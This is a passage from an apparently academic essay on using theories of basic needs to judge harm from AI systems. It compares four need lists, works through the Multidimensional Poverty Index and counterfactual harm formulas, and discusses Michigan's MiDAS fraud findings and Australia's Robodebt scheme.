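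Using a real country as the benchmark shows that the standard is achievable, but Gough concedes that this is hardly the independently derived threshold the theory was meant to provide. Kate Soper objected that Sweden used too much energy for the whole world to copy. Gough answers that the constrained optimum allows for this, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Paul Wetherly objected that a standard tied to what countries have achieved so far is relative to its time and so to a culture. Gough accepts only the first point, calling the theory "relative in time but absolute in space". That is hard to reconcile with having separate benchmarks for Sweden and Sri Lanka in the same year, unless the lower one describes what a government can deliver rather than what its people need.

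The Swedish standard also seems too high for judging harm, since someone slightly less healthy than the average Swede has not suffered anything grave. Des Gasper complained that Doyal and Gough start from avoiding serious harm and end up demanding something close to human flourishing. He recommended a narrow account of needs for minimum requirements and a broader one for the good life. Gough calls the criticism "well taken". A regulator using the theory would do best to start from its narrow version and set the threshold at the level of health and autonomy a person needs to take part in ordinary life.

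### Roles, decency and dignity

Braybrooke calls something a basic need if, without it, a person could not carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that people need a genuine choice to take on each role, so being childless does not count as a failure. Braybrooke also compared earlier lists and kept what they had in common. The resulting list includes food, rest, companionship, education, sexual activity, recreation, social recognition and freedom from harassment, which includes not being continually frightened. Sexual activity is on this list but not on Doyal and Gough's because Braybrooke asks what people typically need over the course of a life, and it can meet that test even if a few people are content without it.

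The weakness of defining needs by roles is that society largely decides what a role requires. Summers, in *When Meeting Needs Becomes a Threat to Autonomy*, made this objection to an earlier version of Braybrooke's account, which relied on normal functioning. Many people in Los Angeles consider a car a necessity, and a surgeon who loses the use of her hands loses what was normal life for her. If the surgeon and a Los Angeles resident without a car both have unmet needs, it is hard to say where the list ends.

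Miller (2007), in *Human Rights, Basic Needs, and Scarcity*, keeps two lists of needs. Basic needs are the conditions for a minimally decent life in any society, and societal needs are the longer set of conditions for such a life in a particular society. Miller counts a person as harmed when she cannot live a minimally decent life in her own society. In a country like Britain, that life means being able to support herself without begging, having a secure home and being able to go out in public without fear of assault. Miller grants that a life with only these things would be pretty dull. Shelter from the weather is a basic need, while a fixed home is a societal need in most countries but not among nomads. A homeless Londoner with a dry place to sleep therefore still has an unmet societal need.

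Miller derives basic needs from activities that people engage in everywhere, such as working, playing, learning and raising families. A life is decent if the person can engage in each of these at some point without an unreasonable burden and without giving up another. The resulting list of needs is open-ended and includes food, shelter, health care, education, work and leisure, and freedom of movement, conscience and expression. Miller rejects the alternative of listing what every society recognises as a need, because a society can be wrong, especially about women, and this method might even fail to condemn foot-binding.

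Miller counts any unmet need, basic or societal, as a harm, but holds that only basic needs ground human rights. Using this distinction, a company that sells the same software in many countries can test for basic needs once and then add a list of societal needs for each country. Having a phone might be a societal need in a country where people can claim benefits only through an app.

Nussbaum's ten capabilities, which Gough (2003), in an earlier version of *Lists and thresholds*, reproduces in full, are the broadest of the four:

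1. life of a normal length
2. bodily health, including food and shelter
3. bodily integrity, including safety from assault
4. senses, imagination and thought
5. emotions
6. practical reason, or planning one's own life
7. affiliation with others, and the social bases of self-respect
8. living with concern for other species
9. play
10. political and material control over one's environment

Nussbaum first drew up the list by following Aristotle's method of identifying areas of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices. Later versions start from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, and Nussbaum revised them after discussions with academics and women's groups, notably in India. Claassen and Düwell (2012) argue in *The Foundations of Capability Theory* that Nussbaum cannot use the idea of a dignified human life to select the items as she intends. This seems right at least for the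 less obvious items, since people who believe in dignity can easily disagree about whether it requires contact with animals. Nussbaum acknowledges the lack of consensus on that item, and Gough finds it incredible that it should rank with bodily integrity.

Gough's other complaint is that Nussbaum's list neglects the daily problems of the poor. David Clark surveyed people in a South African township and a village about what they thought a good life involved, and concluded that Nussbaum pays little or no attention to income, reasonable jobs, rest and personal safety. The complaint is partly unfair, because Nussbaum includes safety from assault and an equal right to seek employment. But she leaves the minimum level of each capability largely to national or local decisions, so an inspector could not use her list alone to judge whether a family has enough.

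The table compares the four lists on some of the items that matter most for AI.

| Item | Doyal and Gough | Braybrooke | Miller | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health care | Yes | Implied by keeping the body intact | Yes | Health, but not care |
| Safe workplace | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Having work | No, but economic security | A role, not a listed need | Yes | Equal right to seek it |
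| Play or leisure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Yes | Not named | Opportunities for it |
| Other species | No | No | No | Yes |
| Free expression | A precondition of critical autonomy | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from intrusion | Not named | Freedom from harassment | Not named | No unwarranted search or seizure |

Some of the gaps between the lists matter less than they appear to. All four lists include health, for example, so all four give a reason to object to a dangerous factory. The disagreement over play does matter, because someone can be healthy, autonomous and active in society and still never have any fun. Soper called Doyal and Gough's list "somewhat puritanical and limited" for this sort of reason. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, doubts that there will ever be a single true list, because a list for justifying human rights has a different purpose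 from one for dividing a national budget. If a definition produces too long a list for its purpose, Pölzler thinks this may be a reason to change the definition. A harm standard is meant to separate grave losses from the rest, which favours a short list, and the entry on other species would be an early candidate for removal.

### Soper's dilemma

Soper, in a review also called *A Theory of Human Need*, doubts that any list can be both universal and useful. Few people deny that humans need whatever keeps them alive and lets them attain the good, but that principle is too general to guide a housing department. Once a theorist specifies what the good is and what it requires, readers from elsewhere can object that the list only reflects the values of the theorist's own culture. Aristotle, for example, would probably have listed good meat, wine and leisure as needs of male citizens, and allowed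 women and slaves less.

Doyal and Gough use universal satisfier characteristics, the properties that goods must have to meet basic needs in any culture. For example, they claim that everyone needs a certain number of calories, depending on their age, work and climate. This applies even to people who don't eat bread, and it gives an official more guidance than saying that everyone needs health. A nutritionist can check the figure in any country, and a critic who thinks it is a Western prejudice has to show that people somewhere stay healthy on less.

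The reply works very well for food, water and shelter. It is weaker for "appropriate" education and "significant" relationships, because people from different cultures could agree to list these needs but would still disagree about the threshold for what counts as appropriate or significant. Two governments can agree that girls need an appropriate education but disagree about whether it should continue past age twelve. Doyal and Gough can point to evidence about what schooling does for women's health and autonomy, but the governments may also disagree about how much autonomy is enough.

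Soper credits Doyal and Gough with facing the dilemma openly, and prefers their project to the relativist alternative, which gives people who don't care about the poor abroad a respectable excuse for doing nothing. In *Thinking about Human Need*, Doyal adds that relativists need universal standards too. If they say pluralism is better than dictatorship because people flourish under it, they have to say what flourishing is, and Doyal thinks their argument becomes circular without a universal account of need. This is a good reason to want a universal list, though it doesn't show that any particular item belongs on it.

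### Three AI harms under the four lists

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot says yes, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a week later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The bleeding is a grave harm under all four lists.

If he takes the pills for a week and nothing happens, the choice of list matters. Nussbaum lists health, and he is still healthy. Doyal and Gough list appropriate health care, and Miller lists health care. The chatbot's advice was not appropriate, so one could say that a need went unmet even though he was lucky. A developer has good reason to count such cases, because they show how often the chatbot will eventually injure someone. But Doyal and Gough value health care for what it does for health and autonomy, so it would be more accurate to record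 his case as a risk than as a harm.

Thresholds matter when the developer decides where to offer the chatbot. Suppose it answers 95 of every 100 medical questions correctly, while the best clinics in rich countries answer 99 and the best in poor countries answer 90. The chatbot meets the Sri Lankan benchmark but not the Swedish one. Meeting the lower benchmark, the constrained optimum, could justify releasing it in a district with no doctors. But a man's bleeding stomach is as serious in Colombo as it would be in Stockholm, so the constrained optimum should not be used to classify his injury.

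Mass surveillance divides the lists much more sharply. A city might connect its cameras to face-recognition software so that the police can look up where anyone has been in the past year. Suppose the police arrest nobody as a result, and people still go to work and see their friends. None of Doyal and Gough's eleven needs mentions privacy, and there seems to be no harm at the participation optimum. There may well be harm at the critical optimum, because critical autonomy requires political freedom, and people may stop going to protests if they expect the police to check who attended. Miller can reach the same conclusion without the higher threshold, because Miller's list already includes freedom of movement and expression, and the surveillance burdens protesters who use those freedoms.

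Now suppose the city keeps the system secret. Braybrooke's need for freedom from harassment covers people who live in fear, but nobody fears cameras they don't know about or stays away from a protest because of them. Only Nussbaum's list plausibly covers the secret system, through the freedom from unwarranted search, and only if someone decides that looking up a person's movements is a search. A regulator who adopted Doyal and Gough's eleven needs with the lower threshold would have no grounds for calling either system a grave harm until the police used it against someone.

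The last case is a 52-year-old translator whose agency replaces her with a language model. Her unemployment benefit covers rent and food, but she can't find another job as a translator. By Doyal and Gough's list, she probably has economic security while the benefit lasts. They would also ask whether she has opportunities to do things her society values, which might include volunteering or looking after grandchildren. Under Nussbaum's list, she keeps her right to seek work on equal terms, so she has a complaint only if employers turn her down for a reason such as her age or sex. Braybrooke's definition seems to make a job a need, because she can't be a worker without one, but his list includes only things that would equip her for a job, such as education and health.

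Miller comes closest to counting the loss of work itself as harm, but holds that people need the opportunity to work over the course of their lives and without unreasonable costs, so a few months between jobs would not count. If she retrains as a teaching assistant within the year, her need for work is met, even though she has had a bad year. If nobody ever hires her again, it may not be. A regulator who has to classify the redundancy in the month it happens would be guessing whether she will find work over the next fifteen years.

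## How a poverty index turns a list into a number

A government could avoid guessing about one translator's future by counting how many people in the country are below the thresholds and checking whether the number rises after an AI system comes into use. The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) could provide this count, since it has a list of basic deprivations, a threshold for each and a rule for adding them up. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre, publish new figures every year. But the rule for adding up deprivations has effects that make sense in a measure of poverty and are serious faults in a measure of harm.

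### From ten indicators to one number

Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, set out the method behind the index. It has six steps:

1. Choose the indicators and set a cutoff for each. A person below the cutoff is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. For each person, add up the weights of the indicators in which that person is deprived. The total is the deprivation score, which runs from 0 to 1.
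4. Choose a poverty cutoff, k. Anyone whose score is k or more is poor.
5. Replace the score of everyone who is not poor with zero. Alkire and Foster call this censoring.
6. Average the resulting scores over the whole population, poor and non-poor together.

The average is M0, the adjusted headcount ratio. It equals H × A, where H is the share of the population who are poor and A is the average score among the poor. This holds because only the poor have a score above zero after step 5, so the average over everyone is the average among the poor multiplied by their share of the population. H alone would be simpler, but it would miss further losses among the poor. If a woman who is already poor loses her water supply, H stays the same, while A and M0 rise.

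The global MPI fills in the method with ten indicators. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) gives these cutoffs, all of which apply to households:

| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | a child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | nobody old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
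| School attendance | a child young enough for the first eight classes is not at school | 1/6 |
| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | its toilet is not an improved one, or it shares it with other households | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | it has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | the floor, roof or walls are of natural or rudimentary materials | 1/18 |
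| Assets | it has no car or truck and at most one item such as a radio, phone, bicycle or refrigerator | 1/18 |

Health, education and living standards each carry a third of the weight, and the cutoff k is also a third. A person is therefore poor if their household is deprived in any two of the health and education indicators, in one of those and three living-standard indicators, or in all six living-standard indicators.

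The poverty cutoff is needed because almost everyone would count as poor if one deprivation were enough. *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2011) cites a study of India with ten indicators, in which 97 percent of the population were deprived in at least one and only 0.1 percent in all ten. Requiring every deprivation would therefore count almost no one, so somebody has to choose a value in between. Earlier researchers had done this too. Mack and Lansley, for example, counted people in Britain as poor in 1985 if they lacked three or more of 26 items.

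The MPI's list of needs is short. It covers food, water, shelter and schooling, but has no indicator for work, violence or close relationships. Leaving something out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the translator's redundancy would not affect her score unless it eventually left her family without something like food or a child's schooling.

### Five people and an aid programme

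Suppose a village has five inhabitants, each living alone. An aid agency lets an AI system run its programme there for a year. The system arranges for Ada to get electricity. It also confuses Dina with someone else and cuts off her food aid, and she becomes undernourished.

| Person | Deprived at the start in | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | nutrition, electricity, cooking fuel, sanitation | 1/3 | 5/18 |
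| Ben | child mortality, years of schooling, electricity, cooking fuel, sanitation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cleo | years of schooling | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Dina | nothing | 0 | 1/6 |
| Emil | electricity, cooking fuel, housing | 1/6 | 1/6 |

At the start Ada and Ben are poor, so H is 2/5. Their average score, A, is 5/12, and M0 is 2/5 × 5/12, or 0.167. A year later Ada's score is 5/18, about 0.278, which is below a third, so she is no longer poor. Dina's score of 1/6 is also below a third, so Ben is the only poor person. H is now 1/5, A is 1/2 and M0 is 0.100.

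The agency could truthfully announce that multidimensional poverty in the village had fallen by 40 percent in the system's first year, even though the number of undernourished people had risen from one to two.

Without the poverty cutoff, the average of everyone's scores moves in the opposite direction, rising from 0.233 to 0.256. The plain average is therefore right in this case, but it has its own problems.

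### Why the index fell

Censoring causes most of the distortion. Dina's hunger gives her a score of 1/6, but step 5 turns that into zero, so M0 is the same as if she had eaten well all year. Censoring also overstates Ada's improvement. M0 fell by 0.067, but the electricity accounts for only 0.011 of that. The other 0.056 comes from things Ada still lacks, including enough to eat, which dropped out of the calculation when she stopped counting as poor.

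Alkire and Foster intend this. Their "poverty focus" axiom requires the measure to stay the same when someone who is not poor gains something. This is reasonable, because a measure of poverty shouldn't improve when a comfortable household replaces its wood stove. But a harm standard has to cover people who were doing fine until the system made its mistake, and they are the people censoring is most likely to leave out.

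The result also depends heavily on k. With k at 1/6, M0 is the same as the plain average and rises to 0.256. With k at 1/4, Ada still counts as poor afterwards, and M0 falls only slightly, from 0.167 to 0.156. With k at 1/2, only Ben counts as poor, and M0 stays at 0.100. Alkire and Foster recommend checking whether a finding holds under other plausible cutoffs and weights, and this one doesn't. Five people is too few to be a fair test, and a national figure would not change this much because one woman got electricity. But even in a large population, Dina's hunger would add nothing to M0 at any k above 1/6, and neither would the hunger of a million people in her position.

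The index also doesn't register a loss that happens entirely above an indicator's cutoff. Suppose a water company's scheduling software closes the nearest tap, and a family's round trip for water goes from five minutes to twenty-five. At three trips a day they lose an hour, but the cutoff is thirty minutes per round trip, so their score doesn't change. An operator who knew the cutoffs could arrange for losses to fall just short of them. M0 also stays the same if someone who is already deprived in an indicator becomes more so. If Ada needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and her intake falls from 1,500 to 1,000, she is counted as undernourished in both cases.

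Alkire and Foster have two variants that account for the depth of deprivation. M1 replaces each deprivation with the shortfall as a fraction of the cutoff, so Ada's value goes from 0.25 to 0.5. M2 squares that fraction, giving 0.0625 and then 0.25, which puts more weight on the worst shortfalls. The global MPI can't use either variant because child survival and several other indicators are yes-or-no, so they have no fractional shortfall to measure. Both variants also censor the non-poor in the same way as M0, so they would still leave Dina out.

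The plain average does include Dina, but like M0, it has the fault that gains in one need can offset losses in another. Her hunger adds 1/6 to the total, and connecting a household to electricity subtracts 1/18. If the system had connected Ben and Emil to the grid as well as Ada, the three connections would have exactly cancelled the hunger, and the average would have stayed at 0.233. With a fourth connection, the year would have counted as progress. The argument for the London ring roads had the same structure, with drivers' time in place of electricity.

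Changing the weights would change the rate of exchange but not remove it. Even a measure of hunger alone, with nothing to trade against it, would fail in some cases. Suppose all the system did all year was send Dina's food to Ada. One person is undernourished before and one after, so the share of hungry people is the same. Alkire and Foster's axiom of "symmetry" also requires the measure to stay the same when people swap places, because otherwise it would count some people's poverty as more important than others'. That is right for measuring poverty, but Dina has still lost her food, and a regulator can only find that out by following particular people over time.

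### Ravallion's objection to adding up

The weights were controversial from the start. In July 2010, the month the MPI appeared, the director of the World Bank's research department attacked it on a blog run by Oxfam (Ravallion, 2010, *Guest Blog*). He agreed that poverty is about more than income, but complained that the index adds up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. Economists measuring a household's consumption can add rice to kerosene because both have prices, and economic theory justifies using prices as weights under certain conditions, but no comparable theory exists for adding a child's death to a dirt floor.

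The designers therefore had to choose the weights themselves, and Ravallion doubted that many people would accept the results. A child's death carries a weight of 1/6, the same as the combined weight of having a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and having no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. Ravallion conceded that governments sometimes have to make trade-offs like this, but wanted them to do so openly, for a particular country and policy, and not inside an index.

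Ravallion proposed instead measuring each aspect of poverty separately, which would also allow better data. The MPI has to take all ten indicators from a single survey, even where another survey measured one of them more accurately, because it has to show which deprivations fall on the same household. In a follow-up paper, *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, Ravallion argues for a set of indices and says that where some adding up is unavoidable, the weights should ideally match the choices that well-informed poor people would make.

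Alkire (2010) answered a day later, in *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index*, that anyone can break the index down into its parts. Devex's *Debate Brews Over New Poverty Index* quotes her comparing it to a "high resolution lens", since an income poverty figure doesn't show whether the people it counts are also illiterate or malnourished.

This is an advantage over an income figure, but it would not have helped Dina. The standard breakdown of M0 uses the share of people who are both poor and deprived in a given indicator. For nutrition in the village, that share falls from 20 percent to zero, because Ada is no longer poor and Dina never was. The share who are actually undernourished rises from 20 to 40 percent. An official who used the standard breakdown to check on hunger would conclude that the system had ended it. Alkire and Foster do say that a ministry concerned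 only with poverty would want the censored figure, which leaves out people who aren't poor, while a health ministry would want both. An AI regulator, like the health ministry, would want both figures.

A better reply to Ravallion is that separate measures don't show whether the same people have several deprivations. Alkire and Foster imagine two societies, each with four people and four indicators. In the first, one person is deprived in all four indicators. In the second, each person is deprived in a different one. The deprivation rate for every indicator is 25 percent in both societies, so separate measures give identical results. With a poverty cutoff of two deprivations, M0 is 1/4 in the first society and zero in the second. This difference matters if several deprivations at once are worse than the same number spread across several people.

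Alkire and Foster agree that the weights are value judgments, but answer that the MPI's weights are at least public, so people can argue about them and other designers can choose different ones. They also point out that prices don't exist for everything that matters, and that the ordinary income headcount has strange trade-offs too. Governments still use the headcount, even though it stays the same when a poor man loses most of his income and a rich man gains a dollar.

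This seems a fair defence of one poverty measure against others. But it doesn't make the MPI a better harm standard, because deciding whether Dina was harmed doesn't require an exchange rate between her food and Ada's electricity. For that decision, Ravallion's advice to keep the measures separate is better. Alkire and Foster are right, though, that the data should be linked. Losing food aid is more dangerous for a household that also has no clean water, and a regulator with unlinked tables of hungry households and households without water could not find the ones in both.

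### The 2026 figures

UNDP published the latest figures on 12 October 2026. Of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered, 1.2 billion (18.9 percent) were poor. More than half of them, 617 million, were children. Sub-Saharan Africa had 616 million poor people, just over half its population.

On a like-for-like basis, the total was 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first rise since the index began in 2010. The rise came after chatbots and automated decisions became commonplace, so someone looking for evidence that AI is bad for the poor might be tempted to cite it.

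UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes part of the rise to new population estimates, which alone added 15.8 million poor people in the 95 countries without a new survey. It attributes the other 35.7 million to the combined effect of changes in poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in which indicators successive surveys covered. Only 13 countries had new poverty estimates. Poverty fell in Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan, both as a share of the population and in numbers. In Nigeria both measures rose, reversing the progress of the 2010s.

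In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell, but the number rose because the population grew. Suppose a country of 10 million has a poverty rate of 50 percent, and an excellent AI-run programme helps reduce it to 48 percent while the population grows to 11 million. The number of poor people rises from 5 million to 5.28 million. Someone who judged the programme by this headline number would call it a failure.

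### Why the surveys can't show what a system did

Using the poverty rate would correct for population growth but not for the age of the data. According to Our World in Data's *Share of population living in multidimensional poverty* (2026), countries' latest figures date from 2014 to 2024, so an AI system an agency switched on in 2025 can't have affected any of them. Even a recent survey would probably miss a short episode. A family that goes hungry for seven weeks will appear in the data only if an interviewer visits during those weeks or while someone is still undernourished as a result. Ravallion made a similar point about recessions. He expected the living-standard indicators to change slowly because a household that loses its income still has its floor and its electricity connection.

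Surveys are also too small to pick up most errors by a single system. The matching software, for example, wrongly cuts off 5,000 households a year. In a country of 20 million households, a survey of 10,000 would reach one household in 2,000, which on average means two or three of the 5,000. Analysts could not distinguish those few from the households that went hungry for other reasons.

Household-level data hide further losses. If one member of a household is undernourished, the MPI treats everyone in it as deprived in nutrition. This tends to count too many people, but it also means that the score doesn't change when another member of a deprived household becomes undernourished. Suppose one of the mother's children was undernourished before the payments stopped. When she starts skipping dinner so that the children can eat, the family's score stays the same, although a second person is now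 going hungry.

Comparisons between years are also difficult because the set of countries changes. If a country with many poor people drops out, the global rate can fall even if no one's life improves. This problem is larger in the World Bank's own index, the Multidimensional Poverty Measure. In *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure*, Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that coverage fell from 113 countries to 100, partly because fewer recent surveys were available, and they advise caution in comparing editions.

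The World Bank's index also shows how much the result depends on the choice of indicators. It has no indicator for nutrition, but living on less than $3 a day has a weight of a third, which is enough to reach the poverty cutoff, again a third. Suppose Dina consumes $3.50 a day, including her food aid, and losing the aid brings her down to $2.90. The index then counts her as poor on that indicator alone. If she had started at $6 and lost almost half, ending at $3.10, her status would not change. Her hunger doesn't register in the MPI because it is only one deprivation, but the World Bank's index may count it in full or not at all, depending on whether she ends up below $3.

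These figures also lack a baseline. They measure how people are living, and a regulator would still have to work out how those people would have lived without the AI system.

### The surveys after the American aid cuts

The data are likely to get worse. Much of the MPI has relied on the Demographic and Health Surveys, a US-funded programme that ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries from 1984. According to *Written evidence* (Abdel Ghany, 2026), submitted to a committee of the British Parliament, the United States ended the programme in January 2025 and cancelled a five-year contract worth about $237 million. This affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries.

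Private donors have rescued part of it. The Gates Foundation gave the programme's former contractor, ICF, $39 million for a period ending in June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the existing data available and pays for finishing interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. It doesn't cover other new surveys, or the training and technical help that the programme used to give national statistical offices. A United Nations task force on what should come next reportedly plans to publish its proposals in March 2027. As of August 2026, Abdel Ghany knew of no settled structure for running a successor.

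The MPI also uses other household surveys, notably those of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, so it won't stop. Only 13 countries had new estimates in 2026, but the cuts shouldn't be blamed for that, because many countries went several years between surveys before 2025 too. But if fewer surveys take place, more of each year's change will come from applying an old poverty rate to a new population estimate, as already happened for 95 countries this year. The index could then rise or fall for years with little new information about how people in those countries were living.

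The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argues in *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* that humanitarian emergencies produce too little representative data to establish how the cuts have affected people there. If researchers can't measure the effect of such large cuts, they have little chance of detecting the effect of one agency's matching software in the same kind of survey.

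## Judging AI systems that decide on benefits and aid

A household survey is too coarse to detect one agency's mistakes, so a regulator who suspects a benefits system of causing harm has to start from one decision about one person. To say that the matching software deprived the mother of food, the regulator needs to know how much her family ate in the seven weeks and how much they would have eaten if the software had done something else. The mother can report the first amount, but nobody can observe the second. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a formula for estimating the difference.

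### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The formula is a version of the counterfactual account of harm. Richens and colleagues compare what someone did with a default action that the analyst chooses, such as doing nothing, giving a placebo or following the usual procedure. Harm is the expected shortfall against that default, given what actually happened:

harm = Σ P(y′ | what happened) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

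Here y is the actual outcome, and the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced. U is the person's utility, a number for how strongly they prefer each outcome. P is the probability of y′ given everything known about the case, including the actual outcome. The "max" sets negative differences to zero, so the possibility that the default would have been worse doesn't reduce the harm. A matching formula counts that possibility as benefit.

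Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction, so 80 percent also survive. The treatments would look equal in a trial that counted only survivors, but most doctors would prefer treatment 1.

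Richens and colleagues calculate the harm by giving patients three independent traits. Half are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40 percent resist treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. Patients who die after treatment 1 resist it and aren't robust, so they would have died anyway, and the harm is zero. Only allergic patients die after treatment 2, but half of them are robust and would have lived without treatment. They make up 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of all patients, so the expected harm is 0.1. For a patient who has already died after treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, the chance that the patient was robust.

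Treatment 2 also has a larger benefit, saving 40 percent of patients from death compared with 30 percent for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, and Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An algorithm that maximises average results can therefore give the same score to an option that harms nobody and one that harms some people but helps a few more. Richens and colleagues correct this by subtracting an extra penalty for harm. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one cuts the expected harm by 90 percent and the effect by only 2 percent. A benefits agency could make a similar adjustment when it decides how strong a data match must be before the software stops a payment.

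The figure of 0.1 depends on the allergy being unrelated to robustness. If only robust patients had the allergy, the harm would be 0.2, and if no robust patient had it, the harm would be zero. A trial would give the same results in all three cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. Calculating harm therefore requires a causal model as well as outcome data, though Richens and colleagues show how to find an upper bound without such a model.

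### From utility to a needs score

A needs standard can keep the formula and replace U with a score for one need. For food, the score could be the share of the required calories a person gets, capped at 1. If the mother needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500, her score is 0.75. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an 80 percent chance she would have eaten enough with the payments, which would score 1, and a 20 percent chance that rent arrears would have kept her at 1,700 kilocalories, which would score 0.85. The harm is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22, or about a fifth of the calories she needs for each day the payments were missing.

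The inspector no longer has to find out what the mother prefers, and two inspectors with the same food diary should get the same score. Her anger at the accusation of fraud and the lost money matter only if they change what she eats. But the inspector has to run the formula separately for each person and each need. If the needs were averaged first, a new electricity connection could offset a missed meal in the score, as in a poverty index.

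*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines an action as harming someone only if it causes an outcome below a "default utility" and some other outcome would have been better. Withholding a tip can then be a harm only in a country where people expect tips. Setting the default utility at the point where a person's needs are met would produce something close to a needs standard.

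Richens and colleagues object with an example. Alice steals money from Bob, and a colleague who feels sorry for him gives him the same amount. Bob ends up no worse off than he started, so he isn't below any natural default, and the theft wouldn't count as a harm. Their solution is to hold the gift fixed. Without the theft, Bob would have had both his own money and the gift, so the harm equals the amount Alice stole.

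Holding other people's help fixed works for utility but not for a capped needs score. If the grandmother next door feeds the mother's children for seven weeks, holding her help fixed means comparing what happened with a case where the family had both her cooking and the payments. They would have had more than enough food, but the surplus doesn't raise a capped score, so the measured harm to them is still zero. The score shows a harm only if the grandmother ate less herself, and then the harm is to her. That seems acceptable in a standard for grave harms, as long as something else records the missing money.

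The same technique does help when a clerk would have made the same false match if the software hadn't. The analyst holds fixed the fact that the clerk did nothing and asks what the family would have eaten if nobody had stopped the payments. But the analyst has to decide when to do this, and Richens and colleagues use two cases to show that no single rule works. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob just before another thief can steal two. In the other, she shoots a prisoner to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that she harmed Bob and didn't harm the prisoner.

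The analyst also chooses the default action, and Richens and colleagues' examples suggest that this choice often depends on what someone was obliged to do. If a doctor fails to give the standard treatment and the patient dies, the doctor did harm, because the natural default is to give the treatment. A passer-by with no duty of care does no harm by doing nothing, since that is the natural default for them. The obvious default for a benefit that the law guarantees is therefore the payment the law required, but there is no such obvious default for emergency aid that nobody is entitled to.

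### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefit had committed fraud. The system also looked back six years, so some accusations concerned claims from 2007. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically. The state took the money from people's pay and tax refunds.

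MiDAS probably applied fixed rules rather than learning from data. The evidence is thin, but Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, mentions "rules established in MiDAS" in its account of a later audit.

The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives this as the error rate for findings that no human had reviewed. Other reported rates were lower. In May 2017, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 47.5 percent of the cases reviewed that year, from a group of about 28,000, had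 been reversed. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 85 percent for the finished review, which covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people.

None of these rates measures harm under a needs standard. The $20.8 million in refunds averages about $417 per person accused, but that average doesn't identify the people who missed meals. Someone who had since found a well-paid job might only have been annoyed to lose a tax refund, while someone still out of work might have needed it for rent. To measure the harm, a regulator would have to use the correct legal decision as the baseline and then ask each household what the seized money would have paid for.

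That default also counts some real hunger as no harm. Suppose the computer correctly identified a fraud and imposed a fine so large that the person couldn't buy food. If the fine was lawful, the harm is zero, because the default action would have caused the same hunger. If the default is no fine, the harm is as large as it would be for an innocent person. A needs standard alone can't determine which default to use, since the person is equally hungry either way.

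According to an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the claimants sued the agency for taking their property without giving them the right to be heard, rather than for leaving their needs unmet. Someone whom the state falsely accused of fraud, but who cleared their name before it took any money, would have no unmet need as a result. The legal remedy also had gaps. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 people, and Michigan Public (2022) notes that it left out some whom the agency had wrongly accused. The state agreed to refund the claimants more than it had falsely claimed from them.

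### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did not use machine learning, and its central step was a division. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the official inquiry's description of how it worked:

1. The welfare department compared the income that a benefit recipient had declared with what employers had reported to the tax office.
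2. If the figures differed, it told the recipient to go online and explain why.
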